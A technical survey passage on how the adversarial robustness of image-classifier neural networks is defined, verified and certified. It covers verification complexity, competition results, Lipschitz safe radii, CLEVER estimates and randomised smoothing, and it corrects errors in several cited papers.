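Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measurements. Constraint satisfaction is the share of images for which the property holds everywhere in the ball, and only a verifier can establish it. Constraint security is the share of images for which an attack finds no violation. Constraint accuracy is the average share of randomly chosen points in the ball that satisfy the property.

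Random sampling gave 100% for standard robustness and more than 98% for strong classification robustness. But on the baseline network, which was smaller, standard robustness held throughout the ball for only 0.5% of clothing images. Both standard robustness figures can be right because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, as in a linear classifier. Typical noise can therefore change the output by much less than δ = 10 even when the worst perturbation changes it by more.

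The two measurements that take less compute, random sampling and attacks, both give upper bounds on constraint satisfaction, just as attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Neither measurement bounds the other, because random sampling occasionally finds a violation that an attack misses.

The attack results on the 100-unit networks mostly agree with the logical ordering. Lipschitz training protected better than standard-robustness training against attacks on either property. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness. Data augmentation made the small networks less robust than the baseline. It helped an 18-layer convolutional network, but less than the other methods did.

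### Local and global robustness

All four definitions are local. Each applies to the ball around one chosen input, so a proof for one photograph does not cover another. A global definition requires the same condition around every possible input.

Classification robustness cannot hold globally unless the classifier always predicts the same class. Suppose it classifies input a as "cat" and input b as "dog", the two inputs are 1 apart, and ε = 0.1. We can get from a to b in ten steps of 0.1. Each step stays inside the ε-ball around the previous point, so the class cannot change at any step. The classifier must then classify b as "cat", which contradicts the assumption that it classifies b as "dog".

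*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes an exception that relies on ties. Suppose two classes have equal scores for every input from −0.5 to 0.5, one class scores higher below −0.5, and the other scores higher above 0.5. If a tie counts as keeping either class, this classifier is robust everywhere for ε up to 0.5. Wurm gives the radius as 1, but the ball of radius 1 around 0 contains inputs on both sides of the tied interval. The exception does not apply to a classifier that must choose a single class.

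Standard robustness does not have this problem because, with δ = 0.1, the probability of "cat" can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 in six steps of 0.1, each of which satisfies the condition.

Global Lipschitz robustness is the same as ordinary Lipschitz continuity, whatever ε is, because one can divide any long path into steps of length ε or less and add up the changes. The local version is much weaker, since it compares each point only with the centre of the ball. Wurm's example is a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. Its value at x differs from its value at 0 by at most |x|, so it is Lipschitz robust at 0 with L = 1, but it is discontinuous at every other point.

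### How hard the checks are

Wurm proves that checking local classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate records whether each ReLU unit passes its value on or returns zero, and which output condition fails. With those choices fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly determine whether an allowed perturbation fits the certificate. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, and no known method solves every problem in co-NP in polynomial time.

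Verification is hard because a network can have so many on-off patterns. Thirty ReLU units have up to 2³⁰ of them, about a billion, and 100 units have up to about 10³⁰. Verifiers can skip most patterns because many units cannot switch within a small ball, but the worst case explains why Casadio and colleagues reduced the size of their networks.

Standard and classification robustness are logically independent, but Wurm shows how to convert a question about one into a question about the other. To check standard robustness, one builds a larger network that outputs every difference g_i(x + r) − g_i(x), the negative of each difference, and the constant δ. Standard robustness holds exactly when no other output ever exceeds δ. For example, if two outputs of the original network change by 3 and −4 and δ = 5, the new network returns 3, −4, −3, 4 and 5, and 5 is the largest. To check classification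 robustness, one adds up the amounts by which the scores of other classes exceed the true class's score and checks that the sum is 0 throughout the ball.

Global standard robustness is also co-NP-complete, and global Lipschitz robustness is at least as hard. For a linear network, all the local checks take polynomial time in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Classification and standard robustness are at least as hard to check in the ℓ2 norm as in ℓ∞, and possibly harder, because the ℓ2 ball does not have flat sides and the certificate does not lead to a linear program. Wurm does not treat strong classification robustness separately. The same certificate argument works for a threshold on a raw score, which is a linear condition, but a threshold on a softmax probability generally is not linear.

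### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main-track benchmarks.

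A tool called α,β-CROWN won both years. It computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the outputs over the whole ball. When these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and computes tighter bounds for each.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that ran a PGD attack and then computed bounds without splitting cases solved 1,551.

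Benchmark designers choose problems to suit the tools and the time limits, so the 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of ordinary networks and images. One benchmark consists of small vision transformers, a type of image network, with about 70,000 parameters each. It uses a radius of only 1/255, and its designers removed the images that an attack could defeat and those that a simple method could verify.

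A set of networks that one of the organisers trained specifically to be easy to certify is more informative. He gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The CIFAR-10 results are below, in per cent. The last column is the sum of the certified and undecided images.

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
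| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 to 36.83 |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 to 35.92 |

At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust, because the verifier leaves so many of its images undecided. At 8/255, the verifier decides almost every image, but the networks classify only 57% to 58% of unperturbed images correctly.

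Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Even a correct proof often assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and very close to a decision boundary the rounding can change the outcome.

The competition's image benchmarks mostly test classification robustness. Properties that compare a network's outputs at two variable inputs, such as global standard robustness, were harder to write down because the competition's old file format did not allow a specification to use the same network twice. The Vehicle tutorial warns of a similar limit in Marabou. VNN-LIB 2.0, the file format introduced in 2026, allows a specification to reuse a network, and every main-track benchmark now has a version in this format.

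### Stability and sensitivity in ISO/IEC 24029

International standards use different words for similar ideas. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (24029-2, 2023) covers proofs of robustness by formal methods. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies.

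A classifier is stable if it makes a particular decision for every input in a stated domain. This is close to classification robustness, especially since the user is expected, under the standard, to know the right output in advance. Sensitivity is usually a threshold on how far the output may vary, which is standard robustness with the threshold as δ. But the two terms overlap. For a network that predicts a number, stability also means that the output stays nearly constant, and one of the standard's sample stability questions is whether the variation is below a threshold.

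Neither property corresponds to Lipschitz robustness, because neither compares the size of the output change with the size of the input change. Neither property corresponds directly to strong classification robustness either.

The standard defines a domain more broadly than an ε-ball, so a domain can contain, for example, every rotation of a photograph by up to 5 degrees. The standard also distinguishes local from global properties, and notes that global ones are easier to specify when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. The valid values of a single pixel are harder to list.

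A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and separates the terms more clearly. Stability means an invariant output, and sensitivity means an output that stays within a certain neighbourhood or a change in the model's confidence. Under one of its methods, a system counts as robust if the share of failed tests is below a threshold set in advance. The choice of tests matters because, as the results of Casadio and colleagues show, a network could pass every test with random perturbations and still have almost no images for which the property holds throughout the ball. The draft states that its statistical estimates are not guarantees, and it includes adversarial testing among its methods.

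### A drone controller and its choice of δ

Classification robustness has no meaning when a network outputs a number instead of a class, but standard and Lipschitz robustness still apply. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. A network with six inputs and 11 hidden units steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass. They trained one version of the network normally and another with a penalty on the steepest slope that PGD could find around each training point.

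Some of their properties are global, covering the whole range of the training data. One requires the controller to always pitch the drone down when it is at least a distance y* above its target path. Marabou could prove this only for y* of 46 or more with the ordinary network, and 30 or more with the adversarially trained one. Kessler and colleagues describe a region this wide as useless in practice.

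Their local property was meant to test Lipschitz robustness. Because of Marabou's limits, they could not include the distance between the inputs in the formula, so they replaced it with a fixed bound:

‖g(x + r) − g(x)‖ ≤ L/ε

This is standard robustness with δ = L/ε, whereas a Lipschitz bound implies δ = εL. L/ε is larger than εL by a factor of 1/ε², which is 10,000 at ε = 0.01. It also changes in the wrong direction, since a smaller ball allows a larger output change. The units are wrong too, because L is output change per unit of input change and has to be multiplied by ε, not divided by it, to give an output change.

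Kessler and colleagues correctly say that their property is weaker than Lipschitz robustness, and that any violation of it also violates the Lipschitz bound. This is true whenever ε is below 1. But we can learn very little about the Lipschitz constant from a successful proof. The table lists some of their results with both values of δ. The last two columns give the percentage of training points that passed.

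| ε | L | δ tested, L/ε | δ implied, εL | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | timed out | 92.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 17.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | timed out | 13.6 |

In the third row, a Lipschitz constant of 10 would guarantee the δ that Marabou checked, although the row is labelled L = 0.001.

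The ordinary network's success rate also rises from 96.1% to 98.5% when the ball grows tenfold and δ stays at 0.1. This is impossible if both rows cover the same points, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Timeouts may have changed which points counted.

The specification, as printed, limits the output change in only one direction and measures it from an output stored with the training data. If the stored outputs are training targets and not the network's own outputs, the test mixes robustness with prediction error. That would explain why the success rates depend much more on δ than on ε. The adversarially trained network does at least as well in every row where both networks have a result, but this could mean that it is more robust, that it fits the training data better, or both.

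## From a bound on output change to a safe radius

A bound on how much a classifier's outputs can change guarantees that the predicted class stays the same only if the bound is small enough relative to the margin. How small it must be depends on how we measure the output change.

### Half the margin, or the margin over √2

Let m be the margin, so that the true class y has a logit z_y at least m above every other logit z_j. Suppose a perturbation moves no logit by more than δ. The true logit falls by at most δ and any other logit rises by at most δ, so

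new difference ≥ (z_y − z_j) − 2δ ≥ m − 2δ

This is positive whenever δ < m/2. No weaker condition would do, because at δ = m/2 the top two logits can meet halfway.

Now suppose that δ limits the ℓ2 length of the whole vector of logit changes, d. The difference between logits y and j changes by d_y − d_j. This is the dot product of d with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

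|d_y − d_j| ≤ √2·‖d‖₂ ≤ √2·δ

The class is therefore safe when δ < m/√2. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, reach the same condition by finding the nearest logits at which the true class ties with another. For the logits (3, 1, 0.5) with the first class true, the margin is 2 and the nearest tie is (2, 2, 0.5), at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.414. An ℓ2 limit of 1.2 protects this class, but a limit of 1.2 on each logit separately does not, because the top two logits tie if each moves half the margin, or 1, toward the other.

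### Adding a Lipschitz constant

These conditions concern the output, while an adversary controls the input. A Lipschitz constant L connects the two, because it limits the output change to εL. With both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, the class is safe when εL < m/√2, so every perturbation shorter than the following radius is harmless:

safe radius = m / (√2·L)

With the logits (3, 1, 0.5) and L = 4, the radius is 2/(1.414 × 4) = 0.354.

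*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) states the rule for any ℓp norm. The class is safe if 2^((p−1)/p)·L·ε < m, where L is the Lipschitz constant in that norm. The factor in front is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, so the ℓ∞ radius is m/(2L). L also changes with the norm, so the value 4 cannot simply be reused.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) misplaces the factor of 2 in the ℓ∞ condition, giving it as m > Lε/2 instead of m > 2Lε. For example, a classifier with one input x and the logits x and −x has L = 1 and, at x = 0.3, a margin of 0.6. Under the printed condition, every perturbation below 1.2 would be safe, but the class can flip once the perturbation exceeds 0.3, which is m/(2L).

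Unlike a loss gap, the safe radius does not depend on how confident the classifier is. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both m and L by ten, so their ratio does not change.

Bounding each difference between logits separately often gives a larger radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides each difference z_y − z_j by its own Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result. In the example, suppose the constant is 3 for the difference between the first and second classes and 5 for the difference between the first and third. The two radii are 2/3 ≈ 0.667 and 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the safe radius is 0.5 instead of 0.354. The third class determines this radius, even though the second has a higher logit. For a linear classifier, the radius found this way is the exact distance to the boundary.

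### The smallest perturbation that changes the class

The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest r, in a stated norm, for which the classifier assigns x + r a different class from x. Researchers usually start from a correctly classified x, so a different class is a wrong one. A certified radius is a lower bound on the size of this perturbation, because no perturbation within that radius changes the class, and the size of any successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound. If an attack on the example, whose certified radius is 0.354, succeeds with a perturbation of length 0.9, the minimum lies between 0.354 and 0.9.

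A complete verifier can always determine whether a given radius is safe if it has enough time. On small networks, it can be used to halve the interval repeatedly until the two bounds are as close as the user likes. On larger networks the interval usually stays wide, mainly because L is hard to bound well.

### How to bound L, and how loose the bounds are

Szegedy and colleagues described the simplest bound when they introduced adversarial examples. Each layer has a norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the product of these norms is an upper bound on L. The norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, and the norm of a ReLU is 1. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, also has a norm of 1 if the windows do not overlap. Avant and Morgansen point out that some papers overlook the case where the windows overlap. With 3 ×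 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, one value can be the maximum of four windows, so the norm is √4 = 2.

The product is loose because it is exact only when every layer receives its input in the direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they stretch every vector by 3. Mangal and colleagues note that the error grows with depth. This happens because the overestimates multiply. If the factor for each of ten layers is 50% too high, the product is about 58 times the correct value.

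A local bound covers only the ε-ball around one input x, where many ReLU units cannot switch on. Avant and Morgansen calculate the highest value each unit's input can reach in the ball. If that value is negative, the unit outputs zero everywhere in the ball, so they drop the unit. If the unit's input is −3 at x and can rise to at most 1, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 4, so they scale its weights by 1/4. They then multiply ε by the norm of the reduced layer to get the radius of the ball for the next layer, and repeat the process there. A larger ball lets more units switch on, so the bound increases with ε. To find the safe radius, they raise ε until ε times the local bound reaches m/√2.

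Their results for one image per network, as ℓ2 radii, show how much this helps:

| Network | Accuracy | Radius from the product of norms | Radius from local bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 99% | 0.00051 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 84% | 0.00039 | 0.0042 |

The local radius is about 100 times larger for the digit and 11 times larger for the photograph, but it is still tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an adversary limited to a radius of 0.0042 can change only one value in the whole photograph by one step of 1/255. For one image and one ε, the calculation took about a second for the CIFAR-10 network and 52 minutes for VGG-16, a much larger ImageNet network.

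Abuduweili and Liu avoid the calculation by predicting L from a network's depth, width and the variance of its weights. Their formula, derived from random matrix theory, gives the expected L for randomly initialised networks, and they assume it also holds for trained ones. It suggests that wide, shallow networks have a smaller L. But a radius computed from an expected L is not safe, since the actual L may be higher.

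Another approach is to build the network so that the product is small from the start. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, L is at most 1 and the safe ℓ2 radius is at least m/√2. Anil and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with such ℓ2 limits on their weights cannot represent even the absolute value function. A ReLU flattens slopes whenever it returns zero, and under these limits no later layer can restore them. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves slopes, and they prove that networks built this way can approximate any function with L = 1.

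### CLEVER estimates the radius without guaranteeing it

For large networks, Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant from samples. The constant of z_y − z_j over a ball equals the largest norm of its gradient in that ball. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the highest value in each batch. Following extreme value theory, they fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and use the fitted limit as their estimate of L. Their score, CLEVER, is the logit difference divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

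The theorem behind the score guarantees safety only when the score is computed from the true constant. An estimate that is too low makes the score too high, and this happens in the paper's own results. The table compares average scores with the average size of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen class, here the runner-up. Both columns use the ℓ2 norm.

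| Network | Average attack perturbation | Average CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, 7-layer convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.212 | 0.134 |

A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a successful attack's perturbation on the same image, so the average bound cannot exceed the average perturbation. The average score does exceed it for both networks with one hidden layer. The score can also be too large for individual images even when the average score is below the average perturbation. When the target was the least likely class, the score exceeded the attack perturbation for 25% of images on Inception-v3 and 4% on ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues describe the excess on Inception-v3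 as fairly small.

The sampling may be part of the problem. In a ball with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume is near the surface, so if the radius is 5, about 70% of uniformly random points lie more than 4.998 from the centre. The samples therefore give almost no information about slopes within 0.3 of the photograph, where the attacks succeed.

Ian Goodfellow raised a more general objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He argued that an estimate of a lower bound is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and that gradient masking makes the estimate fail just as it makes gradient attacks fail. When gradients are masked, the gradient at a point does not show how the output changes over a longer step. For instance, if software rounds every pixel before classifying an image, the output is constant between rounding thresholds. The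 gradient is then zero at almost every sampled point, and the score rises to its cap even if crossing one threshold changes the class.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a response from CLEVER's developers, handles networks with a non-differentiable processing step by substituting the derivative of a smooth approximation, so that the sampled gradients are useful again. This helps when the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient, but the score is still not a guarantee.

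### From one radius to a distribution of radii

Robust accuracy at one ε does not distinguish an image that fails just beyond ε from one that withstands perturbations ten times as large. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore measure the critical epsilon of each correctly classified image, which is the largest ε at which a verifier can prove that the class stays the same. Apart from rounding and timeouts, the critical epsilon equals the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation.

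They tested 12 ordinary MNIST networks on up to 100 training and 100 test digits each. For every digit they searched a grid of 200 ℓ∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399, running several verifier queries in parallel and stopping any query that another had already answered. If the verifier proved that 0.003 was safe and found a counterexample at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. Timeouts or other errors widened the interval between these two radii for only 61 of the 2,301 network-digit pairs. The search still takes a lot of computation, averaging about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per training digit with two queries in parallel.

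For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical epsilons were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues used a test that can reject a distribution but cannot confirm one, and with at most 100 digits per sample it could miss moderate departures. They found no significant difference between training and test digits. Digits that were robust on one network tended to be robust on others. Most of the distributions for adversarially trained networks were not log-normal, and on many CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks complete verification required too much computation to give precise results.

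The shape matters because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, which raises the average. Take a hypothetical network with a median critical epsilon of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Its average is 0.034, but 5% of images fail below 0.013. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting that lower figure. Their "robustness margin", which is unrelated to the margin between logits, is the quantile of the critical epsilons at whatever failure rate the user considers acceptable, such as 5%. In their experiments, they needed about 100 images to reliably identify the more robust of two networks if they assumed a log-normal distribution, and at least 200 if they did not.

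### Robustness-perturbation curves

Attacks can give similar information about networks that are too large to verify. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of the highest loss in a fixed ball. The robustness-perturbation curve plots, for each ε, the share of images for which the attack needed a perturbation larger than ε. Suppose the attack needs perturbations of 0 (already misclassified), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 for five images. Robust accuracy is then at most 60% at ε = 0.02 and at most 40% at ε = 0.04. The curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy, as is any estimate made with attacks.

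They evaluated 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, and ranked them with AutoAttack at a range of radii. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the radius ε changed. In the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves may be unimportant, because models with nearly equal accuracies can easily swap places. But one pair of CIFAR-10 models had robust accuracies of 58.9% and 70.3% at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and the model with 58.9% was ahead at larger radii.

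The choice of norm also had a large effect. To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real one on every image. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in ℓ∞ was 16th in ℓ2, and the one that ranked first in ℓ1 was 16th in ℓ∞. But this ratio doesn't show where two curves cross, and it depends on which other models are compared.

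The combination of attacks was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 radius on all 13 models that were not used to design it. In ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on average. All the attacks in the combination use gradients, so gradient masking could make a model look more robust than it is.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after a low-compute attack already lies below an established model's curve after a high-compute one, they reject the new model, because further attacks can only lower its curve. This is sensible for choosing between models, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower.

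### Is ℓp certification worth the cost?

Critics of certification object that the ball does not describe what most real attackers can do, and that complete verification takes too much computation time. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, cite 2021 methods that needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small network. They also acknowledge that companies deploy models vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that few use certified defences.

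The main argument for certification is that no future attack within the ball can push accuracy below the certified figure. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant within ε of each input. These assumptions exclude cases like the altered MNIST digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

Defenders of the ℓp ball answer the objection to it by pointing out that nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person", and that a second network trained to judge similarity could itself be fooled. They also note that methods for ℓp balls extend to some other changes. For example, a rotated photograph may be far from the original in pixel values, but the angle of rotation is a single number that a certifier can restrict to an interval.

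Proponents of certification largely agree with the critics that verifying networks after ordinary training takes too much computation, and they recommend training networks to be certifiable. With a global bound on L, a certificate requires only the margin m and one division, so a system can check every input as it arrives and decline to answer when m/(√2·L) is below ε. The input in the earlier example, with a radius of 0.354, would pass at ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141, a common ℓ2 radius in this research. If an adversary has moved an input by no more than ε and it passes, the classifier gives it the same class as the original. That class can still be wrong, and an adversary can also perturb inputs so that the system refuses to answer.

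Mangal and colleagues argue that if the classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate and robust, and its distance to the boundary exactly equals its margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Certifiable networks therefore need not be less accurate in principle, although many researchers believe they must be. The argument doesn't establish that training can find such a function, and Mangal and colleagues accept that it may require much larger networks. The low accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification at 8/255, described earlier, suggests how much accuracy can be lost in practice, although those networks used a different norm and training method.

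The case for certification is therefore strongest where an attacker can edit the digital input directly and an undetected error does more harm than a refusal or a less accurate model. An ℓp certificate covers only a small part of what attackers can do when they use stickers, new camera angles or entirely different inputs.

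## Guarantees in which epsilon and delta concern probabilities

So far, ε has been the radius of the ball and δ the largest allowed change in the output. Some robustness guarantees instead use the letters as in differential privacy, a method of protecting people whose records are in a database, where both limit how much the probabilities of a program's outputs can change. From here, R therefore denotes the largest allowed size of a perturbation, until the discussion of probabilistic robustness, where ε is the radius again.

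### From database records to pixels

A differentially private program adds noise to its answers, so that changing one record in the database has little effect on them. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

Let ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, so that e^ε ≈ 1.649. If an output has probability 0.20 for one database, it has probability at most 0.34 for the other.

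Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images count as neighbours if they differ by a perturbation of size at most R in a stated norm. Their defence, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, and picks the class with the highest expected score, which is the average score over the noise. Against ℓ2 perturbations, Gaussian noise added directly to the image needs a standard deviation of

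σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · R/ε, for ε ≤ 1

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, σ is about 6.2 times R. The guarantee also holds for anything computed from the noisy values, so the rest of the network can have any structure.

The inequality also applies to expected scores. The expected value of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the inequality at every t gives

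E[score at x] ≤ e^ε · E[score at x + r] + δ

and the same holds with x and x + r exchanged.

### When the class cannot change

Let p_A be the highest expected score at x and p_B the second highest. After a perturbation, the top class still has at least (p_A − δ)/e^ε, and every other class has at most e^ε·p_B + δ. The prediction is safe if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

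p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)·δ

With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and a runner-up score of 0.2, the right-hand side is 2.718 × 0.2 + 2.649 × 0.01 = 0.570. A top score of 0.60 passes the test, because it can fall only to 0.358 while the runner-up can rise only to 0.340. A top score of 0.55 fails, although there may be no perturbation that changes the class.

The condition becomes much harder to meet as R grows. With the same noise and δ, doubling R doubles ε to 1. The top score would then have to exceed 1.51, which is impossible.

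Lecuyer and colleagues point out that the condition is exact for any δ, provided the expected scores are known, so δ is not the chance that the certificate is wrong. The uncertainty comes from estimating those scores by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. For ten classes, 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts every expected score within 0.017 of its measured average. To allow for this error, the measured top score in the example must exceed 0.63 instead of 0.57.

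PixelDP was the first certified defence for ImageNet. It certified about 60% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but reduced ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. Its bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations were too loose to be practical.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the Gaussian noise but replace the privacy argument with a tighter one. They start with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the top class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

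R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.282, so R = 0.25 × 2.563 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues restate PixelDP's bound in their notation. With the same three numbers and the best choice of ε and δ, that bound gives a radius of only 0.195.

The proof for two classes looks for the base classifier that a given perturbation harms most. A perturbation r shifts the centre of the noise from x to x + r. Of all classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A around x, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to r. Its probability of returning the top class falls to

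Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖₂/σ)

In the example, this probability is 0.75 for a perturbation of length 0.3, 0.50 at 0.64 and 0.375 at 0.8. Every other base classifier gives a probability at least as high, so the class of g does not change for perturbations shorter than 0.64. Nobody can prove a larger radius from σ, p_A and p_B alone, because f might be the flat classifier. For the linear classifier used earlier, with w = (2, −1) and a score of 1.5, p_A is 0.910 at σ = 0.5. The formula then gives a radius of 0.671, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

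The result is also a case of the half-margin rule for Lipschitz functions. Smoothing ensures that Φ⁻¹ of each class probability changes by at most ‖r‖₂/σ, so L is 1/σ. The margin between the transformed probabilities is 2.563, so m/(2L) is again 0.64. Because the noise gives a known Lipschitz constant without analysis of the network's layers, the method works for networks too large for a verifier.

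*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a newer form of differential privacy and obtains the same radius as ordinary smoothing, so differential privacy is not inherently looser. The paper also certifies defences that process an input in several noisy steps, each of which can depend on earlier results. The values of 1/σ² for the steps add up, so two steps with σ = 0.707 give the same radius as one step with σ = 0.5.

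### What the smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to g. The base classifier f can have adversarial examples very close to x, and can even be wrong at x itself, as long as it usually gives the right answer under noise. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use g, which means classifying many noisy copies of every input.

The certificate also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. They set p_B to 1 − p_A and certified an input only if the bound on p_A was above one half. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top class, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The largest radius the method can certify is 3.8σ,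 which requires all 100,000 copies to get the top class. With 100 copies, the maximum would be 1.5σ.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the classifier returned no label for 12% of images. An adversary can raise that share by pushing the vote close to a tie.

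The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that were correctly classified and certified at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

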